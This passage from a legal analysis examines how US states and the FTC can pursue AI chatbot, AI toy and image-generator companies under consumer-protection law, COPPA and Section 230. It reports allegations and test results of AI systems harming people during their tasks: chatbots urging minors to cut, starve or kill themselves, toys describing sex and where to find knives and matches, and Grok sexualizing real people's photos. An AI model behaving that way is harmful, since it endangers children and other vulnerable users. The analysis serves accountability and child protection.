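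Florida argues that OpenAI's own leaders have called for limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But executives who favour rules for the whole industry have not agreed to an order against their company alone. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models, so the company could argue that part of the order is unnecessary.

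A cautious judge could grant some of the requests and refuse others. Stopping ChatGPT from prolonging conversations with minors would affect other users very little. Banning all minors would take a study tool away from teenagers who haven't been harmed, and the state would have to explain why better safeguards aren't enough. By early December 2026, nobody had reported a ruling on the motion.

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

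Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in Franklin Circuit Court in January 2026. The complaint has five counts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Kentucky alleges that Character.AI manipulated young users and showed them material about sex and self-harm, although the company had marketed it as safe for them. The state also accuses the company of collecting children's data without asking their parents.

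Kentucky's consumer protection statute bans "unfair" practices but defines the word to mean unconscionable. The state therefore doesn't have to meet each part of the federal test for unfairness. But it does have to show conduct bad enough to be called unconscionable, a term judges know mainly from contract disputes.

The facts may support a claim that the design is unfair. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI offered chatbots modelled on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, and cites a demand from Disney that the company remove Disney characters. A company that attracts small children with cartoon characters can hardly argue that it didn't expect them to use its product. Kentucky also alleges that chatbots calling themselves therapists gave minors mental health advice.

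In October, Kentucky added to its allegations with a new filing, which claimed that the chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). If the state can produce those chats, they will be far more direct evidence than a survey of lonely teenagers.

Character Technologies can point out that it has restricted what minors can do on the app. The attorneys general of Illinois and other states object that these limits are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. The company's bankruptcy has made that objection more urgent, and they have raised it with the bankruptcy judge in Delaware, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

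Bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection law, though it can make collecting money much harder. Kentucky's claims are still allegations, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them in the papers it reviewed.

| Test | What the enforcer must show | Likely difficulty in a chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Federal unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and benefits do not outweigh | Emotional harm alone rarely counts |
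| Florida's older unfairness test | A practice that offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious | OpenAI can urge the court to follow the federal test |
| Florida unconscionability | No meaningful choice, and unreasonable terms | The state objects to safety features more than to contract terms |
| Kentucky unfairness | Unconscionable conduct | Most guidance comes from contract disputes |

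### The invented app without its advertisement

The invented companion app has two possible design faults, and the attorney general should plead them separately.

The better claim is that the company let its chatbot carry on as before after its filter flagged talk of self-harm. In 30 of the 80 flagged chats in which a minor seemed to be in real distress, the chatbot encouraged self-harm. The state knows of no child who was injured, so it will have to prove that injury was likely, and clinicians can explain why it was. The children could not have predicted the chatbot's replies, and their parents could not see them.

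The company could have fixed this cheaply by replacing the chatbot's reply with a crisis message whenever the filter raised a flag. In the 120 false alarms, users who were, for example, quoting a song lyric would have seen a hotline number they didn't need. Losing the chatbot's replies in the other 50 chats with distressed minors would have been a more serious drawback, because those replies did not encourage self-harm and may have comforted some of the children. Even so, few judges would think this outweighs the harm of telling 30 children to hurt themselves.

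The missing age check is a weaker basis for an unfairness claim. At least 55,000 of the app's 60,000 young users are 13 or older, so they fall within its 12+ rating. A real age check would have let them talk to the same chatbot. It might have kept out many of the younger children, but the state would need to know whether any of the 30 dangerous chats involved those children.

If the company had never advertised the app as "safe for teens", the main deception claim would disappear, and the attorney general might have no case in a state that bans only deception. The claim about the flagged chats would survive almost unchanged under the federal test. The company could argue that parents had no reason to trust the app and should have been more careful, but parents still would not have learned from the company what the chatbot was saying to their children.

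A blunt warning on the download page would help the company more, because parents who read it and still allowed the app would have had a real chance to avoid the harm. The state would then have to focus on children who downloaded the app without asking their parents, and find out how many of the 30 had done so.

In Kentucky the attorney general would also need to show that the company's conduct was unconscionable. The best evidence would be that managers read the 30 chats in March and left the chatbot as it was.

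## Using children's privacy law

A company can violate COPPA, the federal law on data from children under 13, even if its chatbot's replies are all kind and accurate. An enforcer doesn't have to prove an injury or a false advertisement. Congress passed the law in 1998, and the FTC sets the detailed requirements in its COPPA Rule.

### Which companies have duties

COPPA applies to an "operator", meaning someone who runs a commercial website or online service and collects or keeps personal data about its users. Nearly every company that offers a chatbot to the public qualifies. Genuine nonprofits are mostly exempt, as they are under the FTC Act.

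An operator has to comply if its service is directed to children or if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal data from a child. The enforcer needs to prove only one of these.

Whether a service is **directed to children** depends on all the circumstances, including its subject matter, characters, advertising and the age of its audience. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that a service isn't child-directed just because its content is suitable for children. But part of a general-audience service can be directed to children even if the rest is not.

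That could matter for the children's cartoon characters that Kentucky says were on Character.AI. A state could argue that those characters were a child-directed part of the app, even if most of its users were adults. The company might reply that teenagers and adults talk to cartoon characters too. Its records of who used each character could settle the dispute.

A service that is directed to children, but not as its primary audience, may ask users' ages and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. It must ask their ages before collecting most other data, and the form can't default to a set age or encourage children to lie. A ten-year-old who claims to be 14 will usually lose COPPA's protection unless the company learns the child's real age.

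**Actual knowledge.** The US District Court for the Northern District of California examined this trigger in detail in the states' case against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. The court ruled in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (June 2026) that a company must actually know, but that a state can prove this with circumstantial evidence. Willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth, also counts.

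The states pointed to accounts whose users had changed their birth dates to show an age under 13. Meta replied that some people do this to get an account deleted and hide illicit activity, and an employee had reported that 70% of such accounts seemed to be involved in fraud. The states also cited accounts that Meta's reviewers had locked because the photos seemed to show a young child. Meta said a lock proved only that a reviewer had suspected the user was underage, because it told reviewers to lock an account if they were unsure of the user's age.

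The states' best evidence of willful blindness was a 2020 internal memo. According to the memo, Meta had given less priority to enforcing its age limit because knowing about young users put COPPA compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question for trial.

A child may tell a chatbot "I'm 11". The FTC's guidance for ordinary websites says an operator may gain actual knowledge if it monitors users' posts, or if a responsible employee sees a post in which a child gives her age. A chatbot company could argue that no employee read the message. A state could respond that the company's software processed the message, replied to it and perhaps stored the age for later use. No court has settled whether this gives the company actual knowledge.

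OpenAI's age estimates don't settle it either, because an estimate that someone is under 18 doesn't show that OpenAI knew she was under 13.

### What parents must be told and asked

Once either trigger applies, the operator must tell parents what data it collects and how it uses it. It must also get "verifiable parental consent" before collecting, using or disclosing a child's data. Acceptable methods include a credit card payment, a check of the parent's identity document and a video call with trained staff. A "my parent agrees" checkbox isn't enough, because the child can tick it.

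The 2025 amendments also let operators get consent by text message if they take an extra step to confirm it, such as sending a second text. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* notes that this method is available only to operators that don't disclose children's data.

Parents can later ask to see the data or have it deleted, and can refuse further collection. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gives parents no way to request what a child has told ChatGPT. If COPPA applies to that child, this would be a violation separate from the lack of consent.

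An operator also can't require a child to provide more data than an activity reasonably needs. For example, a companion chatbot shouldn't make an eight-year-old name her school before it continues a bedtime story.

### Conversations, voices and memory

A child's chat is personal data if it contains something like a full name or address, or if the company combines what the child says about herself with an identifier such as an email address. Most chats saved to an account should therefore qualify. Even if the child has no account, the company may collect a cookie or device number that counts as an identifier, though the rule allows some uses of these for running the service.

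A recording of a child's voice is also personal data. The rule has an exception for a company that uses a recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. A voice assistant that converts "what's the weather?" into text might qualify, but a companion chatbot that saves the conversation to the child's account probably won't. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers to the rule's definition of personal data. These include voiceprints and facial templates, which software can use to recognise a particular person.

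Florida alleges that ChatGPT remembers users' personal details regardless of their age. The amended rule bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, so a chatbot that promises to remember a child forever would be hard to reconcile with it. Companies must also publish their business reason for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it.

### Using children's chats to train models

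The amended rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. The rule requires separate parental consent before an operator discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.

In commentary quoted by American Legal Blogger, the FTC says that disclosures to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral to a service. If a companion app sends each message to another company's model to get a reply, that disclosure should count as integral, because the app can't work without it. Parents have to agree separately if the model's owner also keeps the messages to train its next model.

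The commentary treats companies differently if they train their own models. They still need parents' consent for training, but they can apparently ask parents to agree to training and chatting in a single request. Many parents would accept both without thinking much about the training.

Deleting a child's data is also difficult after a model has been trained on it. A company can remove the child's messages from its database, but the model may still reflect what it learned from them. The FTC has sometimes addressed this problem through settlements. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had allegedly collected from children illegally.

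### Checking ages without breaking the rule

COPPA can discourage companies from doing the age checks that other child safety rules call for. A face scan collects personal data, so a company that scans a ten-year-old's face to estimate her age may need her parent's consent first. When the FTC amended the COPPA Rule in 2025, it declined to make an exception for photographs used to estimate age.

On 25 February 2026, the FTC announced that it would not enforce the COPPA Rule against certain operators that collect data solely to determine a user's age. The policy covers general services and those directed only partly to children. According to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026), a company must not use the data for anything else and may keep only what it needs for the age check. It must also protect the data, tell parents and children about it, and take reasonable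 steps to choose an accurate method. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the company must still comply with the rest of the rule.

A method that estimates age from ordinary conversations may not qualify, because the company collects those conversations mainly to provide the chatbot. The policy also does not help services aimed primarily at children. Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age Verification Technology* explains that these services should assume that their users are under 13.

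The policy doesn't bind state attorneys general, who can still sue under COPPA over an age check that the FTC would tolerate. In their settlement with Meta, the states gave up specified COPPA claims over the data Meta needs to detect children under 13, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. That concession doesn't cover chatbot companies outside the settlement.

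### The enforcement record

These settlements are among the most useful for judging how COPPA might apply to a chatbot. The middle column gives the government's allegations.

| Company and year | Alleged conduct | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, 2022 | Collected data from Fortnite players under 13 without parental consent | $275 million |
| Amazon, 2023 | Kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' deletion requests | $25 million |
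| Disney, 2025 | Failed to label some YouTube videos as made for children, which allowed data collection for targeted advertising | $10 million |
| Apitor, 2025 | Let a third party collect children's locations through an app for its robot toys | $500,000, suspended because the company could not pay |
| TikTok, 2026 | Let millions of children under 13 open accounts without parental consent | $400 million |

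The TikTok case shows that a large payment doesn't always bring changes to a product. The Justice Department sued TikTok in 2024 on the FTC's behalf. TikTok settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the department specified no action beyond the payment (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case*). TikTok agreed to pay $300 million at once and another $100 million when a court cancels an earlier consent decree (Paganini, 2026, *TikTok Settles U.S. Child Privacy Case for $400 Million*). That decree is presumably the one from 2019, when TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million over similar claims.

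The smaller cases may be closer to the facts of a chatbot suit. The FTC's *Apitor Order* resolved a complaint about location data that the company collected and disclosed without notice or parental consent. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by including another company's software without checking what it collects. Disney's case suggests that a company can be liable for mislabelling one piece of content on a general-audience service, which could matter to publishers of chatbot characters for small children. Amazon's case concerned recordings it could use to improve its speech recognition, but Alexa was not then a generative AI product.

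No COPPA case has yet centered on a generative AI model. The states' case against Meta came closest. They claimed that Meta kept training its models, including generative ones, on data from accounts it had identified as belonging to children under 13. Meta denied this, saying it marked such data as off limits for business purposes.

Meta also argued that COPPA doesn't cover data a company collected before it learned the user's age. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument because the statute requires consent to use a child's data as well as to collect it. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it would help a state that can show that a chatbot company learned a user was 11 and then trained a model on her old chats.

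The judge left the training claim for trial because the evidence conflicted. Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week, so nobody decided whether it had trained its models illegally. The $18 billion settlement also resolved deception and unfairness claims, so its size shows little about what a COPPA claim is worth alone. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

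The Children's Advertising Review Unit, an industry body, found that KidGeni, an AI art service for children, had shared personal data with third parties such as AI training technologies without parental consent, according to the National Law Review. KidGeni disagreed with the finding but promised to get consent before training on users' data. The finding has no legal force, but the unit can refer companies to the FTC if they refuse to cooperate.

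### How states use COPPA's standards

**Suing under COPPA.** A state can sue in federal court for an injunction, compensation for its residents and other appropriate relief. It must normally notify the FTC first, and it can't start a case while the FTC is suing the same company over the same violation.

The Meta ruling made these suits more attractive. Gonzalez Rogers held that the states could seek the profits Meta made from violations, and she refused to apply a four-year time limit to their COPPA claims. The states also had little trouble showing that they had a right to sue. An expert had found that Meta had disabled accounts in all 29 states because the users were too young.

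**Using COPPA in a state claim.** Breaking another law that bans unfair or deceptive practices also violates Florida's consumer protection statute. COPPA should qualify, since the heading of its main section describes it as regulating "unfair and deceptive acts and practices". Florida can therefore use COPPA's standards against OpenAI in state court and ask for state civil penalties, which states can't get under COPPA itself.

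Florida still has to prove one of COPPA's triggers, and its complaint is weak on this point. Florida alleges that OpenAI has actual knowledge because it has been widely reported that young children use ChatGPT, and because children can enter false birth dates. OpenAI can reply that knowing some children use ChatGPT is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. In the Meta case, the states had evidence about specific groups of accounts and still had to go to trial. Florida will probably need similar evidence from OpenAI's records.

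Kentucky sued Character Technologies partly under its Consumer Data Protection Act, a general privacy law. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the claim concerns the company's alleged failure to use age gates, get parental consent or verify identities. The act requires companies to handle data from a known child under 13 in line with COPPA, so Kentucky may face the same argument about whether the company knew a user was under 13.

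Timing could be a problem too. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before Kentucky sued, and it gives companies 30 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Character Technologies may argue that it never got those 30 days, or that its conduct before 2026 falls outside the act.

Another of Kentucky's claims avoids these difficulties. The state alleges under its consumer protection statute that the company "retroactively" reused people's data to refine its model and concealed how it collected and used children's data. If the company told users it was collecting their chats for one purpose and later used the chats for another, that could be deceptive whether the user was 12 or 17.

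### When COPPA displaces state law

COPPA bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent with" its treatment of the same activities. A company might argue that this rules out any state claim about children's data, especially one with extra penalties.

Federal appeals courts have read the clause more narrowly. In 2016 the Third Circuit allowed a privacy claim against Viacom, which had allegedly told parents on its Nickelodeon website that it didn't collect children's personal information. The court reasoned that the claim concerned deception and didn't conflict with COPPA. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Jones v. Google*, a case about tracking children on YouTube, and held that a state may forbid the same conduct that COPPA forbids and provide its own remedies. The FTC supported that reading in a brief, and the court kept its holding in a revised 2023 opinion.

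These decisions help Florida, although its courts don't have to follow them. A state's claim would be less certain to succeed if it held a company liable for data from a user the company should have known was a child but didn't, because Congress chose actual knowledge as the standard for general-audience services. COPPA doesn't regulate teenagers' data, so a company would have trouble naming a federal rule that a state claim about that data contradicts.

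### Children and harms that COPPA misses

Most of the teenagers in the chatbot suits, including 16-year-old Adam Raine, are too old for COPPA, which covers only children under 13. COPPA does not require a company to ask a 13-year-old's parents before collecting her account of her depression. Some state laws fill part of this gap. New York's Child Data Protection Act, for example, has restricted the use of data from anyone under 18 since June 2025.

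COPPA also gives general-audience services a reason not to learn their users' ages. If a company asks and a child says she is ten, it has to get a parent's consent or stop collecting her data. If it never asks, an enforcer has to find other evidence that it knew she was a child. IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, written by a privacy specialist, warns that companies that adopt age checks increase their legal exposure if the rest of their COPPA compliance is poor. A company that never asks can still be liable for willful blindness, but this requires proof that it deliberately avoided the facts, so a small company that never thought about children might escape liability.

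Complying with COPPA doesn't make a chatbot safe. Suppose a mother reads the notice, gives proper consent and lets her 11-year-old use a companion chatbot, which later tells him to stop eating. The company may still have complied fully with COPPA.

### The invented app's youngest users

At most 5,000 of the invented app's 60,000 young users can fall within COPPA, because the rest are too old.

The attorney general should first try to prove that the app, or part of it, is directed to children. The 12+ rating helps a little, but "safe for teens" suggests a slightly older audience, and only one in twelve of the app's minors is under 13. Investigators should look for characters that appeal to small children and for marketing plans that group 12-year-olds with teenagers. In the Meta case, the states used evidence that Meta tracked 12- to 15-year-olds as one group. If the state succeeds, all 5,000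 children count, because the app's company never asked anyone's age and so can't limit its duties to users who said they were under 13.

Actual knowledge would probably cover far fewer children. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 told the chatbot their ages, and employees read 60 of those chats. The state would have a strong claim for the 60 and an arguable one for the other 340. For the remaining 4,600, it would need evidence that the company had learned their ages some other way or had deliberately avoided learning them.

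If the state's consumer protection statute resembles Florida's, the attorney general can plead the COPPA violations in state court alongside the claim about the advertisement. A privacy statute like Kentucky's might not apply, because it generally covers only companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents. The app's 60,000 users who are minors would not meet that threshold unless enough adults in the state used it too.

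## Reaching AI toys and image generators

Most chatbot cases involve a company and the person who uses its product. An AI toy often involves two companies, because the toy maker usually rents the chatbot from an AI developer. With an image generator, the injured child may never have used the product.

### What testers found in AI toys

The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund has tested AI toys for two years. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), researchers bought four toys but could fully test only three because the fourth couldn't stay online. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also examined privacy, parental controls and features that keep children playing.

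In short exchanges, the toys mostly avoided adult topics. But the Miko 3 robot, with its user's age set to five, said where to find matches and plastic bags. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, also said where knives and pills were likely to be. In longer conversations, Kumma discussed sex in graphic detail, which an investigator who talked to it for only five minutes could have missed. The researchers had raised the subject, using a word few small children would know, but the bear then introduced explicit ideas they hadn't mentioned.

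FoloToy suspended sales and changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit, according to Combs (2025). OpenAI, whose GPT-4o was the bear's default model, suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But the GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives, and both it and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers. Alilo had told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review after the bunny failed PIRG's tests that year.

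Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated AI toys an "unacceptable" risk. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children.

Like the tests of chatbots, these don't show how often children hear such answers, and PIRG called its results a sample.

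Retailers can act faster than a court. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Neither company promised to do so in its public reply.

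### Whether a conversation can be a product hazard

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with dangerous household goods, including toys. It can act against a "substantial product hazard", such as a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. A company that learns of a possible hazard of this kind must report it to the CPSC, normally within 24 hours. The CPSC can order a repair, replacement or refund, but generally only after a formal hearing. Murray and colleagues note that virtually all recalls are voluntary.

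In a January 2026 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator urged the CPSC to protect children from the risks of AI products, including toys. The next month, the agency's acting chairman took a narrow view of its powers in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* (Feldman, 2026), saying that the CPSC is "not a content regulator" and has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm.

On that view, the CPSC could recall a talking bear whose battery burns children, but not one that talks to them about sex. It's less clear whether it could recall a bear that told a four-year-old where to find matches and how to light one, if the child then burned himself. A burn is a physical injury, but Feldman also ruled out physical harm that doesn't result from a product's "physical characteristics or operation". A lawyer could argue that talking is how a talking toy operates. Feldman would probably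 disagree, and an agency that doubts its own authority is unlikely to test the argument in court.

Feldman also said that the agency had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring a child. This is somewhat reassuring, but the CPSC relies heavily on emergency room records, and a doctor treating a burn would probably record that matches caused it without mentioning an AI toy's advice.

An enforcer worried about what a toy says will therefore usually need consumer protection law.

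### The toy maker and the AI company

Section 5 requires a toy maker's claims to be true and to have a reasonable basis. The claims differ a great deal between toys.

| Toy | What the company told buyers | What PIRG found |
|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok rocket | Its toys don't discuss "adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects" | In 2025 it refused most dangerous questions but talked about religion and the glory of dying in battle |
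| FoloToy's Kumma | No claim on its website of robust safeguards | Explicit sexual conversations in 2025, but not in 2026 |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Suitable from age 3 | Sexually explicit answers in both years |
| Ropet Kamomo | "Minor Mode" prevents new photos | It took photos with Minor Mode on |

The claim about Ropet would be easiest to disprove, because an investigator can turn on Minor Mode and see whether the toy takes a picture. Curio made the broadest promise, so it might face a deception claim even over a chat about Norse warriors that few parents would mind. Kumma behaved far worse in 2025, but its maker, FoloToy, had promised much less. A state could still argue that anyone who sells a talking teddy bear implies it is fit for a child. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* describes Kumma as marketed as a companion for children, which would support that argument.

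Alilo is a better target for an unfairness claim. A three-year-old can't avoid an explicit answer, and her parents are unlikely to listen to every conversation. The company also knew about the problem by December 2025, so it would struggle to argue that the 2026 results were a surprise.

The groups that wrote to Amazon found more than 50 AI toys on its US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave its age range as 16 to 18. Although sellers may say that this age range warned parents, it is a poor warning, since a parent would reasonably believe the description that matches the stuffed animal pictured. Toy makers also have duties under COPPA because most of these toys are plainly directed to children.

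The AI company is harder to reach. Parents buy the bear without reading OpenAI's policies, so it would be hard to argue that those policies misled them. OpenAI told PIRG that its customers must "keep minors safe", that it gives them tools to detect harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. If OpenAI had advertised that monitoring to parents but not done any, a deception claim would be possible. As things stand, an enforcer would probably have to allege that supplying the model without better checks was unfair.

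*20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa) describes a March 2026 PIRG report on the toys' suppliers. The report found that major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, and PIRG's researchers built chatbots for teddy bears in 15 minutes. An AI company could easily ask each developer whether its product is for children, and test the product if it is.

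The AI company would cite the FTC's reversal in the Rytr case. But the concern there was that Rytr's customers might deceive people by posting fake reviews, whereas the AI company's own model produces the words a child hears from a toy. The case against the company would be stronger if it had kept supplying its model for a toy after learning of the toy's failures. OpenAI cut off FoloToy within days of PIRG's report, which helps OpenAI but also shows that an AI company can act quickly against a dangerous toy.

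An enforcer also has to know which model produced a toy's answers. Kumma let its owner choose among several. It gave the sexual answers while running GPT-4o, but its most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by Mistral, a French company. Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity only in its fine print, as companies that might receive a child's data. Investigators should record the toy's settings, as in any test, and demand the toy maker's contracts with its AI suppliers.

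Suppose the developer of the hypothetical companion app licenses its chatbot to a toy company, which puts the chatbot in a toy bear and advertises the bear for ages 4 and up. The toy company is responsible for that claim. But if the developer's filters have already flagged dangerous replies to teenagers and the developer doesn't tell the toy company, the attorney general has good reason to sue both.

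### Grok's sexual images

Grok is also the name of an AI model unrelated to Curio's rocket. Elon Musk's company xAI developed the model and made it available on his social network, X. xAI now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

Virginia says that Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025. By January, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into realistic sexual images. Researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company responded by limiting image generation to paying users.

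California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company asking it to stop Grok from producing such images, remove those already on X, and let users prevent Grok from editing their pictures. Neither letter was a finding that the company had broken the law.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits on 23 November under their consumer protection statutes. The defendants include SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI. Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most major AI developers use, and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.

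Part of its evidence is the instructions the company published for Grok. Virginia says they told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Some teenagers are adults, such as 19-year-olds, but an image generator that gives users the benefit of the doubt will sometimes mistake a child for an adult.

Virginia's clearest deception claim concerns X's January announcement of changes to stop Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothes. The state alleges that users could still make sexual images through Grok's separate app and website. The companies could reply that the announcement covered only Grok on X, so its exact wording will matter.

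SpaceXSI calls sexual images of minors "abhorrent" and says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused Grok. Both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so the states will need stronger evidence, such as logs of what users requested and what Grok produced. As of early December 2026, the suits were less than two weeks old and their claims were unproven.

### The Take It Down Act

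Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 to deal with intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that hosts users' content has had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A parent can make the request for a child.

The FTC enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties. By 20 May it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain if an image is still up after 48 hours. The agency appears to have brought no case under the removal duty by early December 2026.

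The 48-hour deadline starts with the request, so it doesn't help a girl who doesn't know that a fake nude of her is online. The Act also covers only images that show nudity or sexually explicit conduct. As Masnick, the founder of the website Techdirt, has written, many of Grok's edits would fall outside it because they put people, including children, in bathing suits.

The Act doesn't cover making an image. Its removal duty applies once the image is on a platform, and its criminal provisions punish people who knowingly publish such an image or threaten to. Publishing one of a child is punishable by up to three years in prison.

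Federal criminal law also forbids possessing or distributing a picture altered to make an identifiable child appear to be engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and most states have laws against AI-generated child abuse images. But these crimes generally require proof of what the defendant knew, so prosecutors can more easily charge the person who requested an image than the company whose software made it.

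Minnesota has tried to fill that gap by banning "nudification" technology itself. xAI sued in July to block the law on free speech grounds. Masnick despises such apps but thinks the law is far too broad.

Consumer protection enforcers also have to avoid damaging criminal cases. In September 2025 the FTC settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, which it accused of doing little to block child abuse material. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) argues that the settlement could let offenders go free. Prosecutors often rely on images that platforms found by searching voluntarily. If a government order requires the search, a defendant can argue that the platform searched on the government's behalf without a warrant, and ask the court to exclude the images.

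### The child in the picture

Consumer protection law is usually designed for someone who sees a company's claims and decides whether to use its product. When a classmate uploads a girl's school photograph to Grok, a false statement about Grok's safeguards hasn't misled her, because she may never have read it and didn't decide whether to use the product.

Virginia's suit shows how a state can work around this. It alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards against consumers' "exposure" to harmful sexual images. The deceived consumers are therefore the platforms' users, even though the people in the pictures may have suffered the worst injuries. An order requiring better safeguards would also protect the people in the pictures.

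Unfairness law fits the girl's case better. She couldn't have avoided the injury, and a tool's ability to undress children in images has no benefit to weigh against it. The enforcer still has to persuade a court that she counts as a consumer, but the FTC has some useful precedents. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Accusearch, a website that sold people's private phone records, although the people it harmed were not its customers. In 2015 the FTC settled with Craig Brittain, who had posted nude pictures of women without their consent.

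Neither case involved a company that only supplied a tool. The FTC's 2019 case against Retina-X is closer. Retina-X sold apps for secretly monitoring another person's phone, and the FTC alleged that selling them without making sure buyers had a legitimate purpose was unfair. That case also settled, and the present FTC might prefer its reasoning in Rytr. State statutes that cover only deception, or only conduct in a consumer transaction, are even less likely to help the girl.

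Suppose the invented app adds a picture tool, and a 15-year-old boy uses it to make a fake nude of a girl in his class. The attorney general could argue that the company's "safe for teens" claim misled the boy's parents, who wouldn't expect a safe app to help their son commit a crime. If the state bans unfair practices and its courts accept that the girl is a consumer, the attorney general could also sue over the company's harm to her. If the boy posts the picture, her parents can demand that the platform remove it within 48 hours, but they can't use that process if he only shows it to people on his phone, because no platform is hosting it.

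## Meeting the Section 230 and free speech defences

A state can prove its facts and still lose part of its case, because federal law protects some of what online companies do. Section 230 shields a service from liability for other people's words. The First Amendment protects the company's own words, and sometimes its users' right to receive them. A chatbot company can raise both defences, but if OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's replies are its own expression, it undermines a Section 230 defence that depends on someone else having written them.

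### What Section 230 requires

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when online services mostly carried messages that people had typed. The defence works only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

- Does the defendant provide or use an "interactive computer service"?
- Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information?
- Did "another information content provider" supply that information?

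Section 230 has no exemption for state attorneys general. It does not affect federal criminal law, but it overrides inconsistent state law, whether the plaintiff is a bereaved parent or a state. Companies can also raise it as a defence against the FTC.

Any company that offers a chatbot over the internet meets the first condition. The third, that the content come from "another" provider, raises a new question for AI. A teenager who posts a dangerous dare on a social network supplied the words, but when a chatbot drafts a suicide note for a 13-year-old, it's much less obvious that anyone outside the company did. Morrison Foerster (2026) asks whether such output comes from another provider or is the speech of the company that built or runs the model.

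Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. Two parties can therefore both be providers of the same sentence, and a company that is one of them can lose its protection.

### Who wrote the reply

The state will argue that the reply did not exist until the company's software produced it. Baughman (2026) takes the same view of chatbot output in *Defamation by chatbot*. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. His remark was not a ruling, but Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, agrees with him.

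A company can argue that a model writes only when a user asks and builds its replies from patterns in other people's text. Courts have protected search engines whose software turns someone else's web page into a short snippet. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the issue hotly debated and describes the view that the user and the model create the output together. That view fits some conversations. A boy who types an insult about a classmate and tells the chatbot to repeat it is the insult's real author.

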